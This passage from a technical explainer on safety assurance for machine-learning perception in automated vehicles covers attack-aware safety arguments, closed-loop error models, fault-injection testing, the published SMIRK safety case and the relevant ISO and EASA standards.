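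Designers can make a separate safety argument that assumes interference occurs. They should specify what the attacker can do, such as leaving an object at the roadside without access to the vehicle's software, and which speeds and distances the argument covers. They should then show how the vehicle avoids or limits harm. Lower speeds, stronger brakes, maps and independent obstacle checks help because they do not depend on the attacked detector.

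Tests of a defence should cover the whole system, because the same improvement per frame can have very different effects. Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success in each of the five periods from 50 to 40 per cent. By the formulas above, the chance that a real sign stays hidden falls from 3 to 1 per cent, but the chance that the car accepts a false sign falls only from 97 to 92 per cent. Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a defence against hidden signs needs to work in only one period, while a defence against false signs has to work in all of them.

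Testers should also assume that the attacker knows about the defence. Cao and colleagues tried smoothing the sensor data and retraining the camera detector on altered objects. At best, the attack still succeeded in 66 per cent of cases with smoothing and 69 per cent with retraining, and attackers can adapt to smoothing methods they know about.

Formulas for the whole system cannot replace driving tests. Wang and colleagues' formula gave one older false-sign design an 88 per cent chance of being accepted. When Ma and colleagues tried that design in a driving simulation, the car never stopped for it, because it recognised the sign too late to respond. The two studies may have used different detectors, and the simulated car may not have had a long memory for signs.

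Whole-system tests can also reveal dangers that the stop-sign results do not suggest. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which an altered road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. The 2026 paper calls for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle's response changes what its sensors receive next. Such tests should also include ordinary objects, because a defence that makes the vehicle ignore suspicious detections may also make it ignore real people.

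## Checking the whole system and judging its safety case

Safety measures that work well on their own can interfere with one another. A filter that removes false alarms may also remove real pedestrians, and a confirmation rule may use up the time that a fallback needs. Engineers therefore check the complete chain from camera to brakes, by calculation and in simulated drives. They then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

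### From a table of errors to the chance of stopping

A confusion matrix lists how often a classifier gives each possible label to each kind of object. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use such a matrix to build a Markov chain for a whole car, in which each state is a position and a speed. At every step the classifier labels what is on the pavement and the controller reacts to the label, so the matrix gives the probability of each next state. When a pedestrian is present, their example classifier outputs "pedestrian" in 10 cases out of 15, "object" in 2 and "empty" in 3.

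The road is divided into cells, and the car has to stop in the last cell before the pedestrian. In each step, the car moves as many cells as its speed, then changes its speed by at most one. It slows down for both "pedestrian" and "object" but stops only for "pedestrian", and it speeds up for "empty". With a top speed of 2, you can do the short calculation by hand, working backwards from the stopping cell.

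| Cells to go | Speed | After "pedestrian" or "object" | After "empty" | Probability of stopping correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | stops only after "pedestrian" | drives past | 10/15 = 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 cell to go, speed 1 | too fast to stop | 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 cells to go, speed 1 | too fast to stop | 0.8 × 0.533 = 0.427 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 cell to go, speed 1 | too fast to stop | 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533 |
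| 5 | 2 | 3 cells to go, speed 1 | 3 cells to go, speed 2 | 0.8 × 0.427 + 0.2 × 0.533 = 0.448 |

A car that starts five cells away at speed 2 therefore stops correctly in about 45 per cent of approaches. Oddly, a report of "empty" in the first step makes a correct stop more likely, because a slower car needs more steps and a single "empty" in any of them prevents a correct stop. A tracker would remove this effect by ignoring one such report.

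In one of the paper's own cases, the car starts at speed 10 and has to slow down at every step. It stops only if the classifier avoids "empty" nine times and then reports "pedestrian", which has a probability of $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15 = 0.0895$. (The paper prints 0.895.)

The chain draws a new error independently at every step. If the classifier instead gave the same answer throughout each approach, with the same matrix, both cars would stop correctly 67 per cent of the time. Repeating the same answer helps here because the car needs an unbroken run of good answers. It made the 6-of-12 rule perform much worse, because that rule tolerates scattered misses but not long runs of them. Assuming independence can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the design.

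Engineers can add memory to the chain by recording in each state whether the detector missed the object in the last frame. For objects that the detector always misses, they can calculate a separate chain and weight its result by how common such objects are.

The same method also gives the probability of needless stops. The example classifier labels 2 out of 15 other objects as pedestrians, so a car moving slowly, at speed 1, stops for such an object 13 per cent of the time. Changing the detection threshold to reduce needless stops increases missed pedestrians, and vice versa, so Badithela and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot meet all the requirements by minimising only one of these errors.

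### Training against the errors that matter

Closed-loop calculations can also show which errors a detector most needs to avoid. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, replace the detector with a simple random model of its errors and calculate the risk $\rho(s,\epsilon)$ of making error $\epsilon$ in state $s$, given the controller. They then create more training images for the states with the highest weight:

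$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0)$$

The weight is low if a collision is unavoidable, because a correct detection would not help. It is high if there is just enough time to avoid a collision. They also add the risk to the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, so that the remaining errors tend to be less dangerous.

In the first test, a controller had to balance a pendulum upright using camera images. Underestimating the tilt is worse than overestimating it, because the controller then pushes back too weakly. With 50 training examples spread evenly over all states, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 152 steps out of 500. With 50 examples chosen by weight, it stayed up for all 500 steps in every trial.

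The second test used a camera system that detects other aircraft. Without avoiding action, each of the 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally. The weighted training images reduced these collisions by 33 per cent. The new loss function alone helped slightly, and the two together reduced them by 37 per cent.

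This gain is useful, but it is relative to a baseline detector and does not show that the system meets a safety budget. The method also assumes that the system reacts to each frame without memory of earlier ones. For a system with a tracker, engineers would have to include the tracker's state in the calculation. They would also need new weights whenever the controller changed.

### When perception and planning both fail

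A car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models failures of perception together with failures of the driving policy, the component that chooses the response. The modeled car moves among eight conditions, defined by whether it is fast or slow, at an intersection or between intersections, and braking for a hazard or not. The model's timing comes from recordings of human drivers.

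When perception missed one hazard in 1,000 and the policy never failed after a timely detection, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.2 per cent. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of $10^{-5}$, the chance was over 3 per cent.

Failures of both perception and the policy on the same hazard made little difference. If the policy fails 100 times as often after a late detection as after a timely one, and perception is late for one hazard in 10,000, late detections add only 1 per cent to the policy's failures. But Popov and colleagues acknowledge that even failure probabilities of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$ are probably very optimistic for perception. If perception were late for one hazard in 100, late detections would double the policy's failures.

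The results also depend on how rarely an overlooked hazard leads to an accident. Even at 100 hazards an hour, which is low for this driving data, perception would overlook about 900 hazards in 9,100 hours. If the probability of an accident in that time is 0.2 per cent, fewer than one in 400,000 overlooked hazards leads to an accident. That might be reasonable for much of the ordinary braking in traffic that the data counts as hazards, but surely not for a pedestrian stepping into the road.

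Popov and colleagues recommend such models for early design, when engineers are dividing a safety budget among components. Once a fleet has driven enough for engineers to measure its accident rate precisely, that measurement is less uncertain than a prediction built from many separately estimated parameters.

### Injecting errors into simulated drives

Error injection tests how the planner and controller respond to altered perception output. Nascimento and colleagues simulated a junction where a car had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars had the right of way. They compared the runs with injected errors against 8,695 baseline runs, about 1.3 per cent of which ended in a collision.

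| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| a real car is missing | 5.2 |
| everything in a sector 40° to 60° wide is missing | 4.9 |
| positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| a phantom car appears | 2.2 |
| information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 |
| distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Individual errors differed widely from these averages in their effects. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no measurable effect on collisions, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect. These differences probably reflect the layout of this one junction, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

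The framework decides whether to inject an error either in each control cycle, which lasts about 14.5 milliseconds, or once for the whole run. Deciding in each cycle makes the errors flicker. Even at an error probability of 50 per cent, the chance that an error lasts through a given half-second is about one in 17 billion. If the framework decides only once, any error it injects lasts the whole run. Neither method tests an interruption of half a second or two seconds, although the shortest harmful interruption in the stopped-car example was 0.48 seconds.

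Errors that lasted a whole run raised the odds of a collision 3.9 times, compared with 2.3 times for flickering errors. The first figure greatly understates the danger of a persistent error because it includes runs that had none. The probability that a run received a persistent error was set between 1 and 50 per cent, so only about 18 per cent of these runs contained one. If the other runs had collisions at the baseline rate, roughly one in five runs with a persistent error ended in a collision.

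Another result suggests a problem with the comparison. The smallest distance to another car averaged 8.6 m in the baseline runs, and was 1.6 m shorter when the error probability was 1 per cent and 1.5 m shorter when it was 25 per cent. Hardly any of the whole-run tests at 1 per cent can have contained an error, so something other than the errors may have differed between the baseline and injection runs. Testers should run the injection software with no errors as a control. They should also record how many errors each run contained, as Nascimento and colleagues recommend for future studies.

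A test plan should include bursts whose lengths lie around the limits of the design. For the stopped-car system, at ten frames a second, it might use these gaps:

| Length of the gap | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 frames, scattered | whether the tracker absorbs isolated misses |
| 8, 9 and 10 frames | when the tracker drops the object, and how soon it recovers it |
| 13 to 20 frames | whether danger begins where the calculation predicts |
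| the whole encounter | whether another channel or a fallback prevents the crash |

Testers should try each gap at several starting distances from the obstacle. They should also test gaps that affect two channels at once, and bursts of false alarms long enough to make the car brake.

### A complete published safety case

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, describes how to build the safety argument for a learned component. It has six stages:

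1. define the component's role in the safety of the system;
2. write safety requirements that engineers can test the model against;
3. show that the training and test data suit those requirements;
4. train the model and test it during development;
5. verify it on data that had no influence on training;
6. install it in the system and test the two together.

Each stage ends with its own argument, and the complete process uses 34 documents, data sets and other pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, and published the software and the safety case. One company trained the detector, and another verified it on simulated figures that were not in the training data.

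SMIRK also has an anomaly filter, an autoencoder that rejects detections unlike the training images. The table shows the verification results with and without it.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

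Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets all the requirements. However, the written requirement allows 1 per cent of sequences to fail, while the test allowed 3 per cent. Neither version meets the written limits, because the detector alone raises too many false alarms and adding the filter causes misses in too many sequences.

The average miss rate also hides poor performance on one figure, a male road worker. He accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses caused by the filter. Based on the published counts, SMIRK with the filter missed him in about 8 per cent of images within 50 m, above the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, but not for him.

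The filter can also make an isolated error persist. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting that object for the rest of the encounter. This stops SMIRK from accepting a false object later, but a single wrong rejection can make it ignore a pedestrian until the crash. An assessor should ask whether the image counts in the table account for this rule.

In the main system tests, SMIRK began braking immediately in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the second, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement was to start braking. That is a fair test of the detector, but the safety case for a vehicle would have to count both as crashes and justify accepting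 them.

SMIRK is deliberately limited to driving in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simple shapes such as cones and cubes poorly represent the variety of objects on a real road, and that every pedestrian had the same radar signature. They say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK is useful mainly because outsiders can inspect every step of its safety argument, including the steps that do not hold.

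### What the standards require

ISO 21448 was still a draft when Borg and colleagues wrote their safety case, but it became a full international standard in 2022. It requires developers to identify triggering conditions, test the known hazardous scenarios, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. After release, they must also watch for hazards that the analysis missed.

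ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, data sets, testing, the assurance argument and monitoring in operation. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full standard and which ISO must review within three years.

Aviation rules are less settled. EASA published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Applicants who follow it define the operational design domain, control data quality, show that the model generalises beyond its training set, and decide which data to record in service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning its approach into formal rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been jointly preparing a development standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324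 in Europe. It was still a draft in mid-2025, so an applicant needs to agree with the authority which documents and editions apply.

None of these documents sets one acceptable miss rate for every detector. The developer has to derive the rate from the hazard and defend it, and the assessor has to judge whether the derivation is sound.

### An assessor's checklist

Assessors should first find every place where the argument multiplies probabilities or uses a binomial sum, because each one probably assumes independence.

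| Independence assumed between | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| frames of one encounter | failures per encounter and lengths of runs of misses | the average miss rate |
| encounters | results from many places and objects | many passes of the same sign |
| channels | joint misses, counted against a separate list of objects | different suppliers or sensor types |
| detector and monitor | the share of the detector's misses that the monitor catches | the monitor's overall accuracy |
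| perception and driving policy | injected bursts with the policy running | separate tests of each |

They should then ask what happens at the edge of the operational design domain, where performance can fall sharply. SMIRK with its filter missed 0.6 per cent of children within 80 m but 24 per cent of those between 80 m and about 100 m, the greatest distance in the images. The developer should have tested just outside every limit and should be able to explain how the system detects that it has crossed one. SMIRK's first anomaly filter examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. The final one examines only the area around a detected object, so it may miss nightfall if the detector finds nothing.

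The safety case should also specify in advance which measurements in service will reopen it. For the sign detector, the operator can use an airport map to identify the signs that each aircraft passed and count those that the system never confirmed. The budget of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ allows an average of two failures in 10,000 encounters. Six or more failures will occur less than 2 per cent of the time if the true rate equals the budget, but 93 per cent of the time if it is five times the budget. Six failures would therefore be a sensible trigger for restricting the system while engineers investigate.

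Operators should also count failures at each sign. At the budgeted rate, two failures in 100 passes of one sign would happen by chance in only about one of every 5,000 such sets, so they probably have a persistent cause. Operators should also monitor how often different conditions, such as low sun, occur, because that affects the failure rate.

Changes to the system reopen different parts of the case:

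- after retraining the network, testers repeat the encounter tests for each condition, and recalibrate the margins and the monitor;
- after changing the tracker or confirmation rule, they repeat the burst tests;
- after changing the planner, the speed limit or the brakes, engineers work out the harmful error sequences again;
- after moving or replacing a camera, testers measure the error rates again, including joint misses with other channels;
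- before the system enters a new region or season, the operator checks how often each condition occurs there.

A major update also needs some new test recordings. Developers will have fixed the specific failures they studied in the old recordings, so a good result on them is weak evidence about failures the developers have not seen.
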